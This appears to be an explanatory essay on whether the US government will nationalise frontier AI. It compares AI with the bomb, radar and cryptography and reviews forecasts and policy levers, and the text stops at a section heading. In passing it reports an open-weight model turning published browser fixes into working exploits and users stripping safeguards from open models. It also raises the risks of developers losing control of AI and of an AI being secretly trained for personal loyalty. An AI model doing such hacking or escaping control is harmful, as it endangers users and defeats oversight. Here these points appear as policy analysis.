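It is hard to tell how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computing power, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation, published research and Moonshot's own improvements could each explain part of the difference. An analyst who predicted China's progress only from the number of chips it could buy would have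 underestimated it, much as the CIA underestimated Soviet progress when it based its prediction on uranium ore.

Better security can stop theft, and closing suspicious accounts can limit distillation, but neither stops a capable team from developing the same capability independently. Many teams could do this. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of developers in China, where those near the frontier change over time.

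### What a short lead is worth

A few months or years can still matter a great deal. The United States used its lead to drop two atomic bombs before World War II ended. Some historians think Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after earlier refusing, partly because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans. If they are right, the Korean War might have started later or not at all had the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1952 instead of 1949.

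The clearest use of a short lead in AI is to repair software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. If the usual lag held, the organizations that got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have roughly half a year to do this. AISI cautions that earlier gaps do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month.

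Attackers do not need the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the best models in hacking, could attack Firefox users through flaws that the browser's developers had already fixed. The developers had published the fixes before sending them out as updates, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to both write and install fixes within the lead time.

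Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but deletion does not stop people who already have the files or know where else to find them.

A short lead also limits how careful the leader can be. Ord estimates that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. A developer that planned to build very powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would therefore have competitors close behind and almost no time to make it safe. Ord concludes that researchers have to work on safety and control while making AI more capable.

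Barak doubts that delay changes much in the long run, because an advance that is barely possible at first gets steadily cheaper. After the war, many countries could start bomb programmes at a fraction of the American cost. He argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. AI gets cheaper much faster than the bomb did. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

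Barak is right that denial is temporary, but a delay can be worth having if someone uses it well. The United States spent part of its four-year monopoly negotiating over the Baruch Plan and got no agreement. Six months is long enough to fix many flaws in important software. But if an agency began drafting a federal rule when a dangerous ability first appeared, anyone could probably download a model with that ability before the rule took effect.

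## Military technologies that did not stay with the state

Military importance alone has not been enough to bring a technology under state ownership in the United States. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies supply most of the country's electricity and private customers use most of it. Explosives, steel, jet engines and computers have a similar history. DuPont had been making explosives for more than a century before Groves hired it. The US armed forces were the main early buyers of integrated circuits, the forerunners of today's AI chips, but civilian customers soon bought more.

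Governments could leave these industries in private hands because they only needed to keep the last steps secret. A rival that can generate electricity and build ordinary jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. On this view, an AI model is an input like electricity. An intelligence agency would guard its own data and the tools it builds around the model, and buy the rest.

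This argument is weakest where a model needs little added to it. In 2024, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in a test of real software engineering. It solved between 14% and 23% when run inside a program that let it work through a task step by step. A few engineers could write such a program in a few months, so keeping it secret would not hold a rival back for long. In hacking, some models are already close to finished weapons, as GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox showed. People who prefer the nuclear comparison add that electricity never had a bottleneck like uranium enrichment, whereas frontier AI depends on scarce chips and enormous data centres.

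The US government did try to keep control of two other technologies, radar and cryptography. It gave up much of its control over both.

### Radar and the Radiation Laboratory

A radar set finds distant objects by sending out short bursts of radio waves and timing the echoes. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, the US government's 1945 public account, scientists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany developed it independently in the 1930s. They built on a technique that was already well known. In 1925 Merle Tuve and Gregory Breit, the physicist who later ran the committee on fission papers, had timed radio pulses bouncing off the upper atmosphere.

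Each government kept its radar secret and did not know how far the others had got. When British and American officials compared their equipment in September 1940, they found that one of the British systems and the US Navy's set worked on the same frequency. German radar was generally about a year ahead of American radar.

In February 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, invented the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves. These short radio waves give a sharp picture and need only a small antenna, so a microwave radar set could fit in an aircraft. At a wavelength of ten centimetres the magnetron produced about 15,000 watts, while the best American tube produced about one. Nobody in Washington knew of the invention until a British mission brought a magnetron to the United States that autumn. Bush's NDRC then set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it.

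The organizers of MIT's wartime radar laboratory called it the Radiation Laboratory to mislead outsiders. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on many of the wartime staff, the name suggested nuclear physics, which people thought too immature to affect the war. Recruits signed secrecy agreements before they learned what the work was.

MIT's Radiation Laboratory grew from about 30 physicists at the end of 1940 to 3,897 employees in August 1945. It had around 1,200 scientists and engineers, compared with 1,400 at Los Alamos. MIT received $106.8 million from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, nearly all of it for radar and more than five times what the agency spent on fission. The American Institute of Physics credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war. The United States spent nearly $3 billion on radar, one and a half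 times what it spent on the bomb, according to TIME's *Science* (1945).

On paper, the government had as much control over the laboratory's inventions as over the bomb's, because the contract used the same short-form patent clause. But private manufacturers built most of the radar sets, and the laboratory worked with hundreds of them. A company that made car locks became the military's source for waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves. Laboratory staff often had to teach a new manufacturer the techniques before it could produce anything, so by 1945 much of the American electronics industry knew how to make microwave radar.

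The armed forces also had to use secret technology in battle, where the enemy could capture it. In February 1943 German engineers recovered a radar magnetron from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. By 1945 people in Washington were joking about the secrecy around radar. TIME reported that the president of the Institute of Radio Engineers had told its members they could now use the word radar, "provided you spell it backwards". The magazine blamed the continued secrecy mainly on a patent dispute between American and British inventors.

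The government then published much of what it knew. Its public report on radar cost 15 cents. Isidor Rabi, the laboratory's associate director, had worried since autumn 1944 that once the laboratory closed, only Bell Telephone Laboratories would still know the whole technology. About 250 of the staff stayed on to write it down, which cost about $495,000. McGraw-Hill published their work in 28 volumes between 1947 and 1953, after the Army and Navy had cleared it. The series had sold more than 150,000 copies by March 1951. The royalties went to the US Treasury, and the contract limited the publisher's copyright to ten years, after which anyone could reprint the books.

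Raytheon, General Electric and Westinghouse turned wartime designs into radar for merchant ships and air traffic control. In August 1945 TIME already described radar as a $2 billion-a-year industry, six times the size of the prewar radio business, but wrote that the peaceful uses of atomic power were "still only a hope".

The government may have given up control of radar because other countries already had it, so secrecy protected little, and because civilian customers wanted it. The history of the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which OSRD also funded, suggests that civilian demand mattered. About 800 people there worked on jamming enemy radar and radio. Other countries were working on jamming too, but it had almost no civilian use, and the laboratory never released much detail about its results. This is only one comparison, however, and jamming is unusually sensitive to disclosure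 because an enemy who knows the method can often defeat it.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review in cryptography

For most of the history of cryptography, governments and armies did the serious work. In the United States the field belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so had reason to worry about strong ciphers spreading abroad.

University researchers entered the field of cryptography in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT devised a practical system based on related ideas. Banks and computer companies were starting to send valuable data over networks, so this work had a market.

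In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its cryptography conferences might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, but the letter alarmed researchers. Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, presented two students' papers himself that autumn because the university's lawyer advised that it could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody prosecuted him. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their ideas.

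The government also tried secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for a cipher device, and another on Carl Nicolai and three partners for a cheap voice scrambler. Both sets of inventors complained publicly. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's by October. Most inventors had accepted the reason for such orders during the Second World War, but in 1978 the orders drew attention to inventions the NSA wanted to keep secret. They also could not stop researchers from publishing if they had not applied for a patent.

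Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for voluntary cooperation. In 1981 a panel set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida sat on the panel and dissented. Some researchers took part, but the field continued to publish.

This was close to Gregory Breit's arrangement for fission papers in 1940, which had worked. But Breit asked for secrecy while France was falling, and most of the physicists concerned soon joined the war effort. Inman asked for it in peacetime, on behalf of an agency that benefited when other people's ciphers were weak, so cryptographers had more reason to doubt that the reviewer shared their interests.

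### Export rules and the Bernstein case

Export rules lasted longer because they affected companies that had products to sell. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Many companies exported versions with short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The 40-bit keys common in exported software had about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers.

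The rules did much less to stop free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a strong encryption program that anyone could copy, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to get privileged access to encrypted telephone calls. It proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but leave copies of the keys with government agencies. Buying a telephone with the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted one whose calls the government could decrypt.

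Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint and have many uses besides secrecy. He wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function, partly to prove that the distinction was absurd.

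Bernstein sent the program to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish the code and a set of instructions in English, and even to publish his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only in 1995, after he sued. As FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explains, courts almost never reviewed export licensing decisions, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to challenge one.

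A district judge ruled in his favour in 1996. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the judge ruled against the new rules as well. The government appealed. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges agreed with Bernstein that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, for three reasons:

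- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test.
- The 90-day limit on decisions stopped applying if officials referred the application to the President, and appeals had no firm deadline.
- An applicant could not ask a court to review the final refusal.

The rules were also easy to avoid. Anyone could export source code printed in a book but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. In 1979 the government had argued that publishing the hydrogen bomb article would directly and immediately endanger the country, but it did not argue this about publishing Snuffle.

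The decision covered only source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that they were expressing no opinion on object code, the form that a machine runs. Mark and Scher, however, believe the court denied that object code is speech. Such a ruling would help a government trying to restrict model weights.

Later in 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before that could happen, the Commerce Department changed the rules. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003.

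Commercial and technical pressures probably contributed more to the retreat than the lawsuit did. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed secure payments. The National Research Council had recommended looser controls in 1996. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke the government's 56-bit encryption standard in under three days. By then, the limits on key length were keeping products on the market that customers could no longer trust.

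The export rules did delay strong encryption in mass-market products for years, which presumably helped the NSA. They also did lasting damage, since researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys of the 1990s.

### What set the bomb apart

Five features made it easier for the state to own the bomb. It had one main use, no private customers wanted it, it required a scarce material, it needed vast plants that only the government would pay for, and the state was the only buyer. The table compares these features across the four technologies and adds two that matter for AI: how easily people can copy the finished product and how much harm it could do.

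| Feature | Atomic bomb | Radar | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Destruction | Detection and navigation | Keeping messages private | Almost any mental work |
| Private demand | None | Large after 1945 | Growing from the 1970s | Very large |
| Scarce material | Uranium, plutonium | None | None | Advanced chips |
| Who paid for plants | Government | Government and manufacturers | No plants needed | Companies and investors |
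| Main buyers | Government | Armed forces, later also shipping and aviation | Companies and the public | Companies and the public |
| Copying the product | Needs huge plants | Needs a factory | Easy | Easy for anyone with the weights |
| Mass harm | Proven | Indirect | Indirect | Possible |

These features tend to occur together, so a few cases can't show which matters most, but private demand looks the most important. The best evidence is nuclear power, which used the same materials as the bomb and came under the same law. When companies wanted to build power reactors, Congress let them own the reactors under licence but kept the weapons under government control.

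Who paid for the equipment also matters. The US government bought the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites and still owns them, although civilians all over the world use the signals. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. A government that built a system can therefore own it and give itself privileged access, even if the technology has a huge civilian market.

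### Where AI resembles the bomb and where it resembles cryptography

AI's range of uses and its private demand make it much more like cryptography than fission. A company that loses access to a frontier model may lose a product or part of its daily operations, so it has a reason to resist state control. Nobody outside the government lost a business when Groves took over fission research. The state is also a small customer. The Department of Energy's first funding for the Genesis Mission is about 0.03% of what Epoch AI expects the world to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Other agencies buy AI, but their purchases would have to be enormous to make the state a large customer.

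Advanced AI depends on large data centres, much as the Manhattan Project depended on the plants at Oak Ridge. The state can inspect and license these facilities, whereas it had nothing similar to control in cryptography, since Bernstein needed only a few pages of code. But private investors own most of the data centres, while the government owned Oak Ridge.

AI can spread more easily after someone has trained a model. A newcomer who must train its own model faces a barrier somewhat like the one that protected the bomb. Once a model's weights are online, the government is in much the same position as the prosecutors who investigated Zimmermann after PGP had spread, although a large model needs far more hardware to run than PGP did.

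The possibility of mass harm is the strongest reason to expect governments to treat AI more like the bomb than like encryption. Strong encryption could hide terrorists' messages, but it could not kill anyone by itself. If an AI model could help a small group make a biological weapon or disable a country's power grid, a government would sacrifice much more to control it than the Clinton administration did to control encryption, and would have a better argument in court. The history of cryptography may therefore make state control of AI look less likely than it is. But the harm would have to be clear enough to outweigh the objections of millions of ordinary users, who would probably press for rules aimed at particular models or abilities.

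A major war could also bring AI under tighter state control for a time, making it more like the bomb. During the Second World War the armed forces bought nearly all the radar that American companies made, and a civilian market developed only afterwards. A government at war could similarly claim most of the country's AI computing power. This would be harder than it was with radar, which had almost no civilian customers in 1941, because the government would have to take computing power from people and companies already using it.

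## Forecasts that the state will take over AI

Since 2024, several people have forecast that the US government will take over the most advanced AI, or have urged it to, even though frontier AI would be much harder for a government to own than the bomb was. Others expect the government to gain control in small steps, and some think a state project would be a mistake.

### A government project by 2027 or 2028

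The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In its chapter *The Project*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He was describing what he expected to happen, whether people like it or not, and wrote that he would almost never want the government so heavily involved in an industry.

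His argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, which he expects by 2030. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The government would therefore treat superintelligence as a weapon first and a product second. He gives several reasons why it could not leave companies in charge:

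- Companies could not stop China from stealing the weights without help from US intelligence agencies.
- A chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government's own power for centuries.
- Competition would discourage companies from pausing when a model looked unsafe, and regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week.

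Aschenbrenner expects officials to accept this late and suddenly. He compares it to early 2020, when many officials dismissed Covid until shortly before the country shut down. Within weeks, Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The trigger for AI might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies.

He thinks the project would probably look more like defence contracting than a seizure. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would still be a form of nationalization, because the state would command the work even if it did not own the companies. He concedes that the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but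 may never possess a finished one. After the most dangerous period, companies would be free to sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it built the 707 airliner with technology from its military bombers.

The Covid comparison supports only part of this forecast. Congress spent enormous sums within weeks, but the government bought vaccines from companies that stayed private and separate. Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models to trail the best models by a couple of years, but the measured lag is four to eight months. A merged American project would probably have a shorter lead than he assumed.

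### The call for a Manhattan Project

Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the top recommendation of 32.

The proposal was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. When Axios (2025) asked commissioner Michael Kuiken what the project would involve, he said "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left this to the executive branch. This sounds closer to OSRD's research contracts than to Groves's government-owned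 factories.

It was also unclear what the government would add. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with private partners, is roughly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. A month before the commission's report, Poneman's *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) argued that it was too late for governments to monopolize AI, because the leading developers, the intellectual property and the investment were all in the private sector.

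Supporters of a state project could answer that companies lack security, not money. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all leading American AI companies as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. But it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

### Soft nationalization

In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) offered a different forecast. Cheng and Katzke, who work at the AI research group Convergence Analysis, agree that advanced AI will affect the balance of power and that the US government will insist on staying ahead of China. But they expect the government to add controls over private companies step by step, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

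Those who doubt that the state will take over AI have three main reasons. Officials would worry that a takeover would end the competition that put the United States in the lead. The companies that own several of the leading laboratories are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their plans around AI, so they would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. And the government could probably meet its security needs with weaker measures. Cheng and Katzke group these measures into thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which range from light regulation to something close to state control.

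| Lever | A mild form | A strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent officials inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government picks executives |
| Joint projects | Single contracts | Laboratories merge into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on some training |
| Customers | List of major customers | State agency is the only distributor |
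| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | State agency controls all uses |
| Compute | Reports on chips and data centres | State owns or manages major data centres |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employs key researchers |
| Research | Some research becomes secret | State owns the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports on incidents | Required practices and outside audits |
| Containment | Isolated testing | Government can shut a model down |
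| Shares | Minority stake | Full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | Capped or shared profits |

Many of these levers have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Cheng and Katzke also illustrate, without predicting it, a case that could lead to a full takeover. In their 2035 scenario, a biotechnology startup develops an AI technique that makes it easy to design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups or individuals. The government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans the technique elsewhere.

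This approach is useful because it separates control from ownership. A government can try to keep a model away from China, or stop it from helping hackers, without owning the company that made it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains.

The approach is also hard to prove wrong, because almost anything a government does to an AI company counts as using one of the thirteen levers. The obstacles to a takeover matter less as officials become more frightened. A fall in a company's share price would not stop the President and Congress if they believed the company was about to build something that could kill millions of people.

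A series of government measures could also produce an outcome close to the one Aschenbrenner forecasts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct scarce computing power to that work. If that broad reading of the law held up, there might not be enough chips left for anyone outside the government project to train a frontier model, even though the companies remained private.

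By mid-2026 companies were making their own proposals for government oversight of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a plan from OpenAI with one that Anthropic published eight days later. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator would test models but could not block their release, and the government would get privileged access at most. Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft testing, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

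### Would a state project provoke rivals?

Some critics oppose a state project because they accept that superintelligence could decide a war. Katzke (2025), who also co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*, made this case in January 2025. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival falling behind would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. The premise that justifies the race therefore also makes it dangerous. Katzke calls this a trust dilemma, in which both governments would be safer if neither raced, but each will race if it expects the other to. Katzke concludes that cooperation is achievable, with verification and enforcement.

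Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. As Hatz explains, they adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still retaliate. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country can damage its rivals' data centres and other AI infrastructure, so none dares to bid for dominance. A crash programme to build superintelligence would invite such an attack.

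In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the AI safety organization MIRI, doubt that this standoff would be stable. They point out that it would require security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. Aschenbrenner wants security that even China could not defeat. With that level of security, China would have trouble telling how close the American project was to success, and might decide to attack early.

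Barnett and Scher also list the ways a national project could fail:

- China could overtake it.
- Dangerous abilities could spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- It could start a war.
- Progress could stall for lack of computing power or better methods.
- Its developers could lose control of the AI.
- Superintelligence might not provide a decisive advantage, for example because it could not prevent nuclear retaliation.
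- Officials could use it to seize power, or be unable to agree on using it at all.

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with light regulation of private companies, which is roughly what they saw in 2025. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. In their view, a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, since fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are judgments, and someone more worried about terrorism than about war could accept them and still prefer a national project. Barnett and Scher prefer to build an international "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development everywhere. They think a halt would be easier to arrange under a national project, because the country would have fewer developers.

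The Manhattan Project shows how a country can misjudge a race. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. Groves took command three months later, and his staff kept trying to beat Germany to a bomb that Germany was not rushing to build. China's progress in AI is easier to judge than Germany's was, since outsiders can test many Chinese models, but they can't see whether a secret Chinese project exists or what it is doing.

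### Apollo as an alternative

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national AI programme but think the Apollo moon landings are a better model than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and focused on a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. They argue that countries gain power from AI by using it widely, and that people adopt a technology only if they trust it. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because the public came to distrust it, partly through its association with nuclear weapons, even though they count only 11 deaths from it in the United States over 70 years.

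Their programme would have seven aims:

- Spread AI through society, with education and help for small businesses.
- Fund practical civilian uses, such as health care and teaching.
- Support research methods that companies neglect.
- Invest in safety and security.
- Build a national store of data.
- Expand the supply of energy.
- Use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

Most of what Chessen and Martell propose would leave frontier models in private hands, so their plan is an alternative to state control. Their comparison makes Apollo sound less competitive than it was. The United States went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union, and one study in Hatz's review uses the space race to show how the pursuit of prestige drives international competition. A public AI programme might frighten China less than a secret military one, but naming it after Apollo would not end the rivalry.

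### What a nuclear comparison is good for

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that they have become common in government, where Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In one of her examples, an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model, but any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

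Gibbons does think the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the government already has a safe chain of command. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would put it under an elected official, but one person could still control it.

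The historian Adam Tooze objects that such comparisons are too comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he notes that people tend to choose stories with a reassuring end, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. A Chinese version of his argument, Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), adds that AI is unprecedented because a technology with such large geopolitical effects came out of private companies, specifically ones in search and advertising.

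Hatz offers the best defence of the comparison. Most of the researchers in her review know that the two technologies differ, but she finds that the comparison can still help in three ways.

The nuclear precedent can supply concepts for thinking about AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, borrows from nuclear deterrence, although data centres are very different from missile silos. Other researchers combined a model of arms races with one of competition for patents and found that investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

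A historical comparison can also help people see what will not work. Many researchers have studied whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most looked at the differences between the two technologies and concluded that nobody should simply copy the agency, because it has had trouble enforcing its own rules and software is much harder to inspect than uranium.

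Finally, the precedent can widen the range of options that people take seriously. The Baruch Plan failed, but it makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss as absurd. Some researchers have revived the idea of international control, while others suggest a treaty that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI in exchange for sharing its benefits.

Hatz's choice of studies probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case closely or that made no recommendations for AI. Someone who thought nuclear history had no lessons for AI would have had little reason to write a paper that qualified. She also repeats several of the researchers' warning that the Manhattan Project is a single case that nobody can rerun to see which parts mattered. None of the three uses she describes lets anyone calculate how likely a state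 takeover is.

### One project or several

If the government stepped in, it would have to decide whether to merge the leading companies' work or supervise each company separately. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares these options in detail.

The case for a single project is that it would be more secure and allow more time for safety work. It would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and full access to the government's security experts. American companies would no longer have to race each other, so the project could slow down when a model looked dangerous. Pooling the companies' chips might also extend the lead over China, which would give the project more time.

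Each of these benefits has a limit. A single project would be a more tempting target, and China might attack it harder and sooner. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Regulation could restrain a race between companies, and competition can improve safety, since companies have reason to expose each other's failures. China might respond to a merger by pooling its own resources. A project that the government had created to beat China would also be politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

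The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. The project would also be closer to the government than several companies would be, which would remove another check and make a coup easier. Congress could require the project to license its models to competing companies and could set up independent oversight, but whoever ran the project might later ignore these rules.

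Forethought's researchers are very uncertain about the overall effect, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Barnett and Scher consider such a catastrophe the default outcome. The more likely someone thinks it is, the more they will value a single project's ability to stop.

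The Manhattan Project was weakly supervised, which supports the worry about power. But it pursued different methods of making fissile material in parallel, which shows that a single project need not commit to a single approach.

Forethought also disputes the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of leading developers, but the market can support at least two if it is worth more than twice what it costs to compete. Antitrust law discourages monopolies. A government could stop one company from getting too far ahead by making it sell somewhat older models to its competitors. It could also work with several companies through defence contracts. A compromise would be to let one closely supervised project do the largest training runs and share the resulting models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

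On balance, several supervised companies look safer than one project as long as the government can secure them and make them slow down together. If it can't, the case for merging them becomes much stronger.

### What each position expected for 2026

Few people have put probabilities on a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that experts disagree about how likely a centralized project is. After the commission's report in November 2024, a commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) linked the topic to a question on the prediction market Manifold about an American project, but noted that few people had traded on it. A market with so few traders is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

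Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government AI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, one of its writers expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, with officials trying many of the available policy levers in that time. Cheng and Katzke also predicted that the United States would not slow frontier AI development unless China joined an agreement to do the same. Barnett and Scher expected the government to improve security at AI companies, fund computing infrastructure and tighten export controls before starting any larger project.

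| Position | Expected for 2026 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Alarm in Washington, and serious debate about a government AGI project that starts in late 2026 at the earliest | No such project by the end of 2028 |
| US-China commission | No forecast, but a request that Congress fund a programme to reach AGI | Not applicable |
| Cheng and Katzke | More government levers over companies that remain private, and no American slowdown without China | A sudden takeover, no new controls, or a slowdown by the United States alone |
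| Barnett and Scher | Help with security and computing, and stricter export controls, with a larger project possible later | A government that stays out of AI for years |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Threats or sabotage if a country makes a bid for superintelligence | Rivals that tolerate such a bid |
| Forethought | Close government involvement, which need not mean a single project | Pressures that force a merger despite efforts to prevent it |

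Chessen and Martell, Gibbons and Tooze argued about what governments should do or how people should think, and made no forecast for the year.

New government powers over private companies in 2026 would fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast, but they could also be an early stage of the state takeover that Aschenbrenner forecasts. The clearest test is whether competing American companies are still training frontier models under their own management at the end of 2028.

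## What the US government did about access to frontier models in 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their models. By July the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models, persuaded OpenAI to limit a release, and reportedly begun choosing some of the first users. It relied on existing laws, contracts and private requests, while Congress was still debating new statutes.

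### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

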